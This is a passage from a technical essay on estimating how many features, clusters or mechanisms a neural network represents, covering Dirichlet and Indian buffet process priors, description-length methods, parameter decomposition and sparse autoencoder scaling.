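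Clusters can't overlap, so a Dirichlet process mixture would need 100 of them for the layer with 20 languages and 5 topics. The Indian buffet process allows each item to have several features at once, which fits superposition better. Zhang (2022), in *Sparse Infinite Random Feature Latent Variable Modeling*, uses it as a prior on which features each observation has. The items are now customers walking along a buffet, and the features are dishes:

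- The first item takes a random number of features, drawn from a Poisson distribution (a standard distribution for counts) with mean $\alpha$.
- Item $i$ takes each existing feature $k$ with probability $m_k/i$, where $m_k$ is the number of earlier items that have it.
- Item $i$ then adds a Poisson number of new features, with mean $\alpha/i$.

If 30 of the first 99 items have a feature, for example, item 100 has it with probability 0.3. With $\alpha=2$, item 100 also adds 0.02 new features on average. Every item has $\alpha$ features on average, regardless of its position. The rest of the model gives each feature a direction and a strength, so an activation is a weighted sum of a few directions plus noise, as in superposition.

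The fit to the language-and-topic layer is still imperfect. Every text there has exactly two features, but with $\alpha=2$ the prior probability of exactly two is only 27%, and the prior also allows a text to have two languages.

Knowles and Ghahramani (2011), in *Nonparametric Bayesian sparse factor models with application to gene expression modeling*, tested the process on data with 16 planted factors. They simulated 100 measurements of 100 genes, and took the pattern of which factors influenced which genes from published research on the bacterium *E. coli*. In this version, the customers were the genes rather than the measurements. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, the prior mean was 5.2 factors, but the posterior mean was 16.1, with a standard deviation of 1.46. When the sampler also estimated $\alpha$, the posterior mean rose to 18.3.

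So the data can overcome a prior that is too low by a factor of three. The test favored the model because the simulated strengths and noise were normally distributed, as the model assumed.

### What the priors imply about the count

In the Chinese restaurant process, item $i$ starts a new cluster with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+i-1)$, so the expected number of clusters is the sum of these probabilities over all $n$ items. For $\alpha=1$, the sum is the harmonic number $H_n = 1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n$, roughly $\ln n+0.58$. In the Indian buffet process, the total number of features has a Poisson distribution with mean $\alpha H_n$.

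| Items | Expected clusters, Dirichlet process with α = 1 | Expected features, Indian buffet process with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 98 |
| 1 million | 14.4 | 144 |
| 1 billion | 21.3 | 213 |

Both priors favor some counts over others, even though neither sets an upper limit. Both also assume that the count never stops growing as the analyst collects more items. This may be reasonable for the topics of texts on the internet, but it is wrong for a model with exactly four behaviors.

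### Why the posterior need not settle on the true number

A Dirichlet process mixture can be inconsistent, meaning that its posterior need not settle on the true number of clusters as the amount of data grows. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) proves this for data drawn from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, where the correct number of components is one. The model uses normal components with the correct variance, a standard normal prior on their means, and $\alpha=1$.

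The proof compares the grouping with everything in one cluster against the groupings that leave a single item on its own. By the formula for groupings, one cluster has prior probability $1/n$. Isolating one particular item has prior probability $1/(n(n-1))$, but any of the $n$ items could be the isolated one, so these groupings have a total probability of $1/(n-1)$, which is slightly more than $1/n$ for every $n$.

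Isolating an item also lowers the likelihood only a little. Miller and Harrison show that for large $n$ the likelihood is at least about $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71, times its value for one cluster, whichever item is isolated. The groupings with an isolated item therefore have a combined posterior probability at least 0.71 times that of one cluster, so the posterior probability of one cluster can't stay above 1/1.71, or about 0.59. (Miller and Harrison count only half of these groupings, which gives a limit of 0.74, enough for their proof.) More data don't help, because each new item makes any particular split less probable but also adds another possible split.

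In the full result, the posterior probability of the correct answer goes to zero, because groups of two, three or more items can also split off. Their contributions shrink only in proportion to 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the sum of these fractions grows without limit. The argument suggests that the decline is slow.

Miller and Harrison's *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013) extends the basic result to mixtures with any finite number of components. It covers the Pitman–Yor process, which generalizes the Dirichlet process, and many common distributions, including normal distributions in several dimensions. In all these cases, the posterior probability of the true number of components doesn't converge to 1.

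The main reason is the prior on cluster sizes, not the growth of the expected count. If 10,000 items form exactly two clusters, the Dirichlet process assigns a 10% probability to one of them containing a single item. In one of Miller and Harrison's simulations, with four true components, a typical sample from the posterior had four large clusters and two tiny ones.

Miller and Harrison blame the way people use Dirichlet process mixtures, not the models. The models are very good at estimating the overall density of the data, which a tiny extra cluster hardly changes. Researchers often ignore the tiny clusters when they count, which tends to bring the number closer to the truth. Miller and Harrison object that the analyst is then no longer using the original model, and that it is unclear what model would justify the procedure. Ignoring tiny clusters is also a poor solution for anyone looking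 for rare behaviors, because a real behavior that appeared in 3 of 10,000 outputs could look exactly like an artifact.

The theorem's importance for data sets of ordinary size is uncertain. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) notes that the speed of the effect is unknown and that the choice of $\alpha$ may matter more when data are limited. The six-point example is consistent with that view.

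### A prior on a finite number, and a learned concentration

Miller and Harrison recommend putting a prior directly on the number of components, K, which is finite but unknown. They call this model a mixture of finite mixtures. The prior might be geometric, which gives every positive integer some probability. The shares of the K components then come from a Dirichlet distribution, which at its simplest setting makes all combinations of shares equally likely. If the data come from a finite mixture of the assumed kind, the posterior for K converges to the true number under very general conditions.

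This prior makes tiny clusters much less probable than the Dirichlet process does. If 10,000 items form two clusters, the probability that one of them has a single member is 0.02%, compared with 10% under the Dirichlet process. In the Gibbs sampler, only the weights in steps 2 and 3 change. In Miller and Harrison's simulations with three overlapping normal components and up to 1,000 points, the posterior concentrated on three clusters, while the Dirichlet process posterior did not appear to settle.

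However, consistency guarantees the right number only as the amount of data grows without limit. On a standard data set of 82 galaxy velocities, the same model gave 19% probability each to five and six components and at least 3.9% to every number from three to ten. The low probability it gives tiny clusters also slows a sampler that moves one item at a time, because every new cluster starts out tiny. Miller and Harrison therefore add moves that split or merge whole clusters. Even so, *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) describes these models as much harder to compute than Dirichlet process mixtures when there are many components.

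Another reply is to keep the Dirichlet process but learn $\alpha$ from the data, as most analysts do. Miller and Harrison's proofs assume a fixed $\alpha$. In *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) proved that learning $\alpha$ can make the posterior converge to the true number of clusters in cases where every fixed value fails. As data accumulate, the estimate of $\alpha$ shrinks toward zero at a suitable rate, so the model becomes less likely to split off a new cluster.

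The theorem requires components that have a limited range, like a uniform or truncated normal distribution, and that do not overlap. For ordinary normal components, Ascolani and colleagues prove convergence only when all the data points are identical. Even in that case, if $\alpha$ has an exponential prior, the proof requires the prior's mean to be below 1/16. Miller and Harrison did learn $\alpha$ in their simulations, but they used a prior mean of 1 and overlapping components. Their results don't contradict the theorem, but they suggest that it offers little reassurance about clusters of activations, which probably overlap too.

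### When the clusters have the wrong shape

Both replies assume that the analyst knows the shape of the clusters. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) studied mixtures with a prior on K. They showed that if the assumed shape is even slightly wrong, then under mild conditions, which normal components satisfy, the posterior probability of any given finite number of components goes to zero as data accumulate, so the estimate keeps rising.

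BIC chooses too many components for a lopsided group for the same reason. The problem can also arise with a symmetric group, such as one that follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than any normal distribution.

Cai and colleagues fitted normal mixtures to samples of 50 to 10,000 points. When the data came from one or two normal components, the posterior concentrated on the correct number. When the data came from Laplace components, the posterior moved to higher numbers as the sample grew. This happened even when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution. On gene activity in 3,008 mouse brain cells, the model found the accepted number of cell types with a sample of 100 cells, but exceeded it with larger samples. The posterior could still be narrow at any single sample size, which could make the estimate look reliable.

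Setting an upper limit on K doesn't solve the problem, because the posterior then typically concentrates on the limit. More flexible components don't solve it either, unless they match the data exactly. There is no reason to think clusters of activations are exactly normal, so in practice this objection is more serious than the one about tiny clusters. An analyst can at least check for this by refitting the model to subsamples of increasing size. If the count rises steadily, it reflects the sample size as well as the network.

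### A repertoire of reasoning strategies

In *The Model Knows Another Way* (September 2026), Cui, Long and colleagues studied how many general ways of solving math problems a language model has available. They had Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights attempt each problem several times. For each attempt, they averaged the hidden states (activations) over an early and a middle part of the answer and joined the averages into one vector. They then fitted a Dirichlet process mixture to these vectors, which gave a set of fine-grained components, but they avoided relying on the raw number of components.

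They then read typical correct solutions from the stable components and merged those that followed the same general procedure. This left seven candidate strategies.

Cui and colleagues tested the candidates by giving the model new problems alone, with example solutions from one candidate, or with a short written description of that candidate's approach. A candidate passed if both the examples and the description reliably moved the model's attempts into the matching region of activation space. Irrelevant instructions of similar length and form, used as a control, had almost no effect. Five candidates passed: working step by step, setting up equations, applying a known formula, reasoning backward from the answer, and considering how the solution would change under different conditions.

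The merging shows that the number of components was not the number of strategies. One strategy could span several components, perhaps because its solutions differed in problem type or wording, or because its region didn't have the shape the mixture assumed. The algorithm determined how many components described the vectors well, but Cui and colleagues determined how many strategies those components represented by judging which procedures were the same. Other readers could reasonably have stopped merging at five or ten strategies. Merging also can't separate two strategies that share a component, and Cui and colleagues could easily have missed a strategy that never led to a correct answer, because they read only correct solutions.

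The steering test is better evidence than the clustering because it shows that the model responds differently to the five descriptions. It confirms that these strategies exist but doesn't rule out others. Cui and colleagues found the same families of strategies in all three sizes of model and took this as preliminary evidence that the list is "sufficiently complete". But the models all belong to one model family and probably learned from similar data, so they could easily share the same gaps.

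The strategies were useful in training. Cui and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model with rewards for correct answers and used the five descriptions to vary its attempts. Afterward, it solved 26% of the problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, compared with 17% after standard training and 19% after training with five generic strategies that hadn't come from the clustering. But this is weak evidence that five is the right number, because three or four strategies did almost as well. The average score on math tests was 36.9 with five strategies, 36.3 with four, 36.1 with three, 34.6 with two and 35.3 with one.

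### The cost of inferring millions of features

Strategies number in the single digits, whereas SAEs can have millions of latents. The Indian buffet process is the natural Bayesian counterpart to an SAE, but its standard samplers are poorly suited to that many latents.

Convergence is slow even with few features. Knowles and Ghahramani found that a sampler that proposed new features from the prior took about 5,000 passes to reach a sensible number of features. After they adjusted the proposals, it took about 1,500. On their largest data set, which covered 12,557 genes in 171 people, 1,000 passes took just under eight hours, even though the model needed only about 12 features.

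The sampler starts slowly because, under the prior, it proposes new features for each item at a rate of about $\alpha$ divided by the number of items. A complete pass therefore proposes only about $\alpha$ new features, however large the data set. With $\alpha=300$, the sampler would need more than 3,000 passes to reach a million features, even if it accepted every proposal.

Each pass also requires a lot of computation. In Knowles and Ghahramani's model, one step takes time proportional to the cube of the number of features, or about 10¹⁸ operations per pass for a million features. More generally, Zhu, Chen and colleagues explain in *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods* (2014) that standard samplers of this type have to evaluate the likelihood of the whole data set at every step. An SAE can update its weights after processing a small batch. Variational methods, which replace sampling with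 optimization, are often faster, but they give an approximate posterior and can stop at a local optimum. Many of them also set a maximum number of components in advance, which brings back part of the original problem.

The prior itself is a poor match for SAEs because $\alpha$ controls both the number of features per item and the growth of the total. The SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active latents per token. With $\alpha=300$, the expected number of features under the Indian buffet process is about 5,000 in ten million tokens. In the largest of those SAEs, about 12 million latents were active at least once in a sample of that size. That is more than 2,000 times as many, though many of those latents may not be real features. Versions with extra parameters allow the total to grow faster without increasing the number of features per item, but the analyst then has to choose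 or learn those parameters too.

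## Choosing the number of parts by description length

The minimum description length principle also penalizes extra parts, but it needs no prior over groupings and no sampling. A message can convey a data set by first describing a model, such as a list of cluster centers, and then using the model to describe the data more briefly. More parts make the model longer but usually shorten the rest of the message. The principle is to choose the number of parts that minimizes the message's total length, which can be calculated without writing the message.

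An ideal code describes an outcome with probability $p$ in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so naming one of eight equally common clusters takes three bits. Half the BIC, converted to bits, approximates a description length in which each parameter takes $\frac12\log_2 n$ bits. Nicorici, Yli-Harja and Astola (2007), in *Stochastic complexity of vectors containing cluster structure*, stress that the minimum description length principle doesn't assume the data came from a true distribution. It therefore selects the number of parts that compresses the data best, which may not be the number the network has.

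### Pricing clusters in bits

The simplest application to clustering is the $k^*$-means algorithm, which Mahon and Lapata (2025), in *K\*-Means*, present as a version of k-means without any settings. For $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, with $b$ bits per coordinate, the cost of $k$ clusters in bits is, up to a constant,

$$kdb + n\log_2 k + \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\sum_i\|x_i-c_i\|^2$$

where $c_i$ is the center of the cluster that contains point $x_i$. The formula charges for writing down the centers, then for each point's cluster label (the index cost), and finally for each point's displacement from its center (the residual cost). The residual cost assumes that every cluster is a round normal distribution with variance 1.

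The table applies the formula to the six points from the earlier sections (0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12), with 7 bits per center. The last column repeats the calculation in millimeters instead of centimeters, which multiplies every distance by 10.

| Clusters | Centers | Labels | Residuals | Total | Total in millimeters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 111.1 | 118.1 | 11,115.8 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | 2.9 | 22.9 | 308.5 |
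| 3 | 21 | 9.5 | 1.8 | 32.3 | 210.8 |
| 6 | 42 | 15.5 | 0 | 57.5 | 57.5 |

Two clusters give the shortest description when the points are measured in centimeters, but six do when the same points are measured in millimeters. The assumed variance of 1 sets a resolution, and rescaling the data changes it, even though the user doesn't set the number of clusters.

The algorithm starts with one cluster rather than trying every $k$, and it keeps a provisional split of each cluster into two. After each round of ordinary k-means, it makes one of these splits permanent if that shortens the description. If no split helps, it considers merging the two clusters whose centers are closest.

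Mahon and Lapata tested this on 1,000 two-dimensional points drawn from 1 to 50 planted clusters. When the centers were at least 5 standard deviations apart, $k^*$-means found the exact number of clusters in 99.8% of trials, compared with 57.6% for HDBSCAN, the best of the alternatives. The figure for $k^*$-means fell to 68% at 4 standard deviations, 25.4% at 3 and 9% at 2. Two equally large normal clusters 2 standard deviations apart form a single peak, so the low score at that distance is not a serious failing. But the planted clusters had exactly the shape and width that the formula assumes, so the scores measure only how well the method works when its assumptions hold.

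They don't hold for real data. The test closest to clustering a network's activations used newsgroup posts on 20 topics, represented by averaged activations from the language model Llama 3.1. After these were reduced to a few dimensions, $k^*$-means found 11.2 clusters on average and HDBSCAN found 664. The $k^*$-means result is much closer to 20, but the model's activations may not separate the posts into the 20 topics people assigned them.

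### When does a split pay?

Cluster centers take more bits to describe in higher dimensions. Suppose 1,000 points in 50 dimensions are divided into equally used clusters, with each center stored at 16 bits per coordinate. Going from four clusters to eight lengthens each point's label from 2 bits to 3, which adds 1,000 bits, and the four extra centers add 4 × 50 × 16 = 3,200 bits. Eight clusters therefore give a shorter total description only if they shorten the residuals by an average of more than 4.2 bits per point.

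This threshold corresponds to a minimum distance between clusters. Suppose each of the four clusters is really a pair of clusters whose centers are $D$ standard deviations apart. Splitting a pair lowers each point's squared distance to its center by about $D^2/4$, and saving 4.2 bits per point requires a reduction of 5.8. So the eight clusters give a shorter description only if $D$ is above 4.8. With 100,000 points, the bits needed to describe the centers are divided among more points, so the threshold falls to 1.03 bits per point and a separation of 2.4 is enough. This method would therefore count two clusters 3 standard deviations apart as one in the smaller sample and as two in the larger one.

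The number of bits per coordinate matters too. With 8 bits instead of 16, the threshold for 1,000 points drops from 4.8 standard deviations to 3.8. (The published algorithm leaves the cost of the new center out of its test for a split and compares only labels and residuals. That makes less difference in two dimensions than it would in 50.)

There is more than one reasonable way to encode the cluster labels. Four items can be labeled with two cluster names in 14 ways if both names are used, but these give only 7 distinct groupings, because swapping the names leaves the grouping unchanged. Nicorici and colleagues use a code that counts each grouping once, which shortens the description by $\log_2 k!$ bits. For eight clusters this is 15 bits, which hardly matters. For 1,000 clusters it is about 8,500 bits, which could easily change the best $k$. The sender and the receiver have to agree on a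 code beforehand, and the shortest description is always relative to that code.

### Choosing the size of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE also describes data in two parts. The dictionary is the model, and the description of each activation lists the active latents, their strengths and the remaining error. In 2024 Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed choosing SAEs by the length of this description and called the result an MDL-SAE. On images of handwritten digits, latents for line segments gave shorter descriptions than latents for whole memorized digits or for tiny fragments.

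The principle corrects a bias in the usual training loss, which penalizes each active latent but ignores the size of the dictionary. Naming a latent takes about 20 bits in a dictionary of 1 million and 25 bits in one of 34 million, the smallest and largest sizes in the Claude experiment. If each strength takes 8 bits, 300 active latents from the smaller dictionary take about 8,400 bits per token. To use no more bits than that at the same accuracy, the larger dictionary could have at most 254 active latents per token, even without counting the bits needed to describe its 33 million additional directions.

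However, description length does not fully settle which dictionary is right for the layer with 20 languages and 5 topics. With a plain code, identifying two latents out of 25 takes 9.3 bits per text, while identifying one of 100 combinations takes 6.6. If the layer has 1,000 dimensions and each coordinate takes 16 bits, the 75 extra directions in the larger dictionary take 1.2 million bits to store. The dictionary of 25 therefore gives the shorter description for up to about 454,000 texts, and the dictionary of 100 gives the shorter one for more texts than that. A code designed for texts with exactly one language and one topic needs only 6.6 bits for the 25 latents as well, so with that code the smaller dictionary always gives the shorter description. But to choose that code, the analyst already has to know how the features combine.

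Activations are also continuous, so describing them exactly would take infinitely many digits. The analyst has to choose how much error to accept, and a stricter tolerance usually favors a larger dictionary. Later work, some of it by Sharkey, applied the principle to the weights that compute the activations.

### Splitting the weights into components

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. This method treats all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta^*$ and tries to split it into a sum of components $P_1,\dots,P_C$, each a vector of the same length. Ideally, each component contains the weights for one mechanism, such as the recall of one fact, even if those weights lie in several layers.

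Training adjusts the components to meet three demands:

- **Faithfulness:** the components must add up to the original weights. The loss is the mean squared difference between $\theta^*$ and $\sum_c P_c$.
- **Minimality:** few components should be needed for any one input. For each input, the method estimates from gradients how much every component contributes to the output, keeps the top few, and trains the network made of those alone to give the original output.
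- **Simplicity:** each component should contain little machinery. The method penalizes a smooth substitute for the total rank of the active components' matrices. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes to a single direction, and higher ranks take more numbers to write down.

Together these approximate the length of a description of the machinery the network uses on one input.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. In one of Elhage and colleagues' toy models, which stores 40 features in 10 dimensions, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. Another network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of a second function.

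But the researchers supplied the number of components. They knew the second network had 100 functions and started with 130 components because some stop being used during training. The result shows the method can find the right parts when it starts with 30% too many, which is much easier than finding 100 without knowing roughly how many to expect.

### A count that stayed flat

The original method was impractical for real language models because every component was as large as the network. Its successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), kept the three requirements but built the components from smaller pieces called subcomponents, which are rank-one matrices that each belong to a single weight matrix. For each token, a second network learns to predict each subcomponent's causal importance, which is 0 if removing the subcomponent wouldn't affect the output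 and 1 if the output depends on it.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Training also searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal, in whole or in part, does the most damage, and penalizes that damage. Training started with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 remained in use, about 205 of them on an average token.

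They then repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders, which are relatives of the SAE that imitate a layer's computation, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. This is the best evidence in this line of work that a decomposition can determine its own number of parts. The strict removal test probably explains the stable count, because switching on several narrow duplicates of one mechanism together would distort the output.

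The count still depends on how "in use" is defined and on the penalties. The main run has 9,972 subcomponents with an average importance above one in a million, but fewer than 7,000 that are active at least once per million tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues report that too small a penalty on frequently used subcomponents tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles. In this experiment, they varied the number of available subcomponents but kept the penalties fixed.

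Decompositions with the same number of subcomponents may still contain different ones. When the researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, the most similar subcomponents in two runs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. They suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

The number of parts a behavior needs also depends on how strict the test is. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents alone gave it 0.895, but when the researchers switched the others partly back on in a damaging combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. A selection trained to withstand such interference had 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability dropped to 0.443.

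### Merging subcomponents into components

A mechanism that spans several weight matrices must consist of several subcomponents, so 9,972 may be too high as a count of mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a clustering step that merges subcomponents by description length.

They first mark each subcomponent as active or inactive on every token, counting an importance above 0.01 as active. A group is active whenever any of its members is. The coactivation matrix records how often each pair of groups is active on the same token, and its diagonal gives the number of tokens $s_i$ on which group $i$ is active. With $k$ groups, the cost is

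$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\left(\log_2 k+\alpha\, r_i\right)$$

where $r_i$ is the total rank of group $i$, which is simply its number of subcomponents. Every time a group is active, the description has to name it, which takes $\log_2 k$ bits, and pay for its contents at a price of $\alpha$ per subcomponent.

Suppose there are 10,000 groups, so naming one takes 13.3 bits. Two subcomponents are each active on 100 tokens, 90 of them shared. Describing them separately takes 200 × (13.3 + α) bits. Merged, they are active on 110 tokens and take 110 × (13.3 + 2α) bits. Merging saves about 1,196 bits on names but adds 20α bits for contents, because on 20 tokens the description includes a subcomponent that isn't needed. Merging therefore shortens the description if α is below about 60. If the subcomponents shared only 10 tokens, α would have to be below 0.74.

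The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and ranks all possible mergers by their effect on the cost. It picks one at random, with most of the probability on the best few, so that an early mistake is less likely to decide the outcome. It repeats this until one group remains, then goes back to the point where further mergers stopped lowering the cost. The groups at that point are the components.

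One of the resulting components responds to opening angle brackets and combines subcomponents from two layers, which looks like a sensible merger. But Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the clustering, because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own. The totals they report are for subcomponents, and their toy-model evidence concerns the decomposition rather than the merging. Across random starting points, the merged components had an average similarity of 0.32, only slightly higher than the 0.28 for subcomponents.

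### What fixes the price?

The clustering step has no setting for the number of components, but it does have α. For two subcomponents that are active equally often, and with many groups, merging pays if

$$\alpha<\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

where $c$ is the share of one's active tokens on which the other is active too. With 10,000 groups, this gives the following thresholds:

| α | Overlap above which a pair merges |
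|---|---|
| 0 | None needed |
| 0.74 | 10% |
| 6.6 | 50% |
| 60 | 90% |
| 24,576 | 99.97% |

At α = 0, a component's contents add nothing to the description length, so every merger shortens the description and the process ends with the whole network as one component. Based on the reported averages, that single component has a shorter description than 9,972 separate ones for any α below about 0.28.

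Counting the bits needed to write down a subcomponent does not settle the value of α, because the count depends on what the reader already has. In a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, a rank-one piece consists of 1,536 numbers, or 24,576 bits at 16 bits each. The last row of the table uses this figure, and almost nothing merges there. The figure is right for a reader who receives the explanation of a single input and has no dictionary, but it falls to zero for a reader who already has the dictionary and needs only the names. Bushnaq and colleagues use α to balance these two readers, so its value expresses how much each one matters.

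They chose α by considering how much two subcomponents should overlap before they count as one, and they acknowledge that they didn't explore other values carefully. An overlap threshold is at least easier to defend than a bare number. For example, someone who plans to remove components as units could set it by deciding how often it is acceptable to remove a subcomponent that the rest of its component didn't need.

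A particular value of α would be easier to justify if the number of components stayed nearly constant over a wide range of values, because the exact choice would then matter little. Researchers could also plant mechanisms that span several matrices in otherwise similar networks and check which values recover them. Neither kind of evidence would help with mechanisms whose parts act on different tokens, such as one subcomponent that marks an opening bracket and another that attends to it several words later. The coactivation matrix compares activity only on the same token, so those parts can have no overlap, and any α high enough to keep unrelated subcomponents apart will separate them too.

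## Growing a sparse autoencoder and watching which features persist

Description-length methods require choosing how to count the bits for each part. A more direct approach is to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of increasing size and check which latents reappear. If a layer represents a fixed set of features, every SAE with enough latents should learn the whole set. The size at which SAEs start to learn the same features would then be an estimate of the number of features.

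### How many features could fit

Geometry limits how long that list can be. Superposition relies on directions that are nearly perpendicular, and the number that fit depends on how much they may overlap. Suppose someone picks $M$ directions in a layer with $d$ dimensions by setting each coordinate to $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ at random. The probability that any two of them have an inner product larger than $\mu$, in either direction, is at most $M^2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. If this is below 1, a suitable set of $M$ directions must exist. The layer therefore has room for at least about

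$$M=e^{d\mu^2/4}$$

| Largest inner product allowed | Angle between directions | Room in 4,096 dimensions | Room in 8,192 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | at least 87° | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| 0.1 | at least 84° | 28,000 | 780 million |
| 0.2 | at least 78° | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10³⁵ |

(In the top row the formula gives fewer directions than there are dimensions, so the table lists the perpendicular ones.)

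Later layers also have to read the features. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng require that a single dot product recover each feature's strength to within an error $\epsilon$, as long as at most $K$ features are active and their strengths lie between −1 and 1. If $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ is its strength, the dot product of $a_i$ with the activation $\mathbf{x}$ is

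$$\langle a_i,\mathbf{x}\rangle = z_i+\sum_{j\neq i}z_j\langle a_i,a_j\rangle$$

The sum is interference from the other active features, and it stays below $K\mu$. Setting $\mu=\epsilon/K$ keeps the error below $\epsilon$, so about $4K^2\ln M/\epsilon^2$ dimensions are enough.

With an error of 0.5 and ten active features, this formula gives about 22,000 dimensions for a million features and 33,000 for a billion. With twenty active features, a million would take 88,000. The number of dimensions therefore grows much faster with the number of features active at once than with the total number stored. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that no linear scheme can do much better, because $d$ must grow at least in proportion to $K^2\log(M/K)/\log K$. Adding a ReLU after the dot product doesn't help much. A decoder that solves an optimization problem for every activation needs only $K\log(M/K)$ dimensions,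 up to a constant factor.

These are worst-case figures. On a typical input, the interference terms have different signs and largely cancel. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions and ten active features of strength 1, the typical error is about 0.05.

### Why capacity is not a count

None of these formulas involves the network's weights, so they give two layers of the same width the same capacity, even if only one has been trained or if one belongs to a model that can only add numbers and the other to a model that writes essays.

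Capacity is also extremely sensitive to the overlap allowed between directions. In the formula above, raising the allowed overlap from 0.09 to 0.10 in 4,096 dimensions multiplies the capacity by seven. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tried to measure this tolerance from token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words and word fragments in a model's vocabulary. Guha computed the similarity of every pair of embeddings and set the tolerance at the mean plus two standard deviations, reasoning that pairs above this level tend to be related in meaning or spelling. Most models with nearly perpendicular embeddings had a tolerance of about 0.09 or less.

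Guha also found that training can pack directions much more tightly than formulas for random directions predict. The result is an upper limit on the number of directions available to embeddings and features together, and it relies on the untested assumption that features tolerate as much overlap as embeddings do. A layer may use any fraction of its capacity, so the actual number of features has to be estimated from the activations.

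### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

The oldest procedure of this kind dates from 2022, when three researchers at the startup Conjecture tested SAEs on artificial activations. They built the activations from 512 features, each a random direction in 256 dimensions, with five active at a time on average. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

To compare two dictionaries, they used the mean maximum cosine similarity. For each of the $m$ directions $d_i$ in the smaller dictionary, this takes the cosine similarity to the closest direction $d'_j$ in the larger one, then averages the results:

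$$\text{MMCS}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\,\cos(d_i,d'_j)$$

Two dictionaries that have learned the true features should agree on them, but their other latents will probably differ. Suppose both dictionaries contain the 512 planted features. If the smaller one has exactly 512 latents, the average similarity between each latent and its closest match in the larger one is close to 1. If it has 1,024, half of its latents have no real counterpart in the larger one. Arbitrary directions in 256 dimensions might have a similarity of about 0.2 with their closest match, which would bring the average down to 0.6. The average should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary has the right size.

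On the planted data it did, and two other signals also pointed to about 512. Dead latents, which are never active, almost never appeared in dictionaries of 512 or fewer, and the reconstruction error stayed nearly flat over a range of sparsity penalties around the right setting. Dictionaries up to eight times too large still recovered nearly all the planted features, so overestimating the size did little harm. But larger dictionaries needed larger penalties, so the researchers had to search over both settings at once.

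The same team then trained SAEs on 1,024-dimensional activations from a small language model with 31 million weights. The signals no longer agreed. The similarity between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4, and it was unclear whether it had peaked. Even the largest dictionary, with 102,400 latents, had no dead latents. That could suggest more than 100,000 features, but the team considered this very weak evidence. They suspected noise or too little training data, either of which could keep useless latents active.

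### Why a plateau is hard to find

Later SAEs were much larger and better trained, but they didn't produce a clear plateau either. One reason is feature splitting, which replaced a single San Francisco latent with eleven in the Claude SAEs. In a related problem, absorption, a general latent stops activating on cases that a more specific latent covers. A latent for words beginning with "a" might not activate on words beginning with "ap", because another latent activates on those and its direction already includes the "a" direction. The general latent remains in the dictionary, but with a gap that looks arbitrary.

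A larger dictionary can be worse. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced a language model's activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how much of the model's performance remained. For the outputs of the attention layers, which move information between tokens, dictionaries of about 65,000 latents were less reliable than dictionaries of 16,000 with the same L0. He and colleagues suggest that splitting and absorption may be the causes but did not test this.

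Changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, also changes the directions an SAE learns. Peng and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs of equal size on the same embeddings with different seeds. The two SAEs shared 92% of their directions at size 512, 87% at 4,096 and only 54% at 32,768. Two large SAEs can therefore disagree on nearly half of their directions even when they are the same size.

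The number of dead latents is no longer a useful signal of how many concepts a network represents, because it depends partly on the training method. Modern methods are designed to revive dead latents. Peng and colleagues added a loss term that trains inactive latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. They quadrupled the term's weight for their largest Gemini SAE because too many latents stayed dead at the usual setting.

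#### Curved features

A single curved feature could also use up many latents. Two coordinates can describe the circle of months, for example, but an SAE can reduce its loss by covering the circle with many latents, each active on a short arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, call this tiling and work out when it would crowd out other features.

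In their model, feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so a larger $\alpha$ makes rare features rarer. If the SAE assigns $n_i$ latents to it, the remaining loss on that feature is $n_i^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that additional latents keep lowering the loss, but slowly. Training has to divide $m$ latents among the features to minimize

$$\sum_i p_i\,n_i^{-\beta}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_i n_i=m$$

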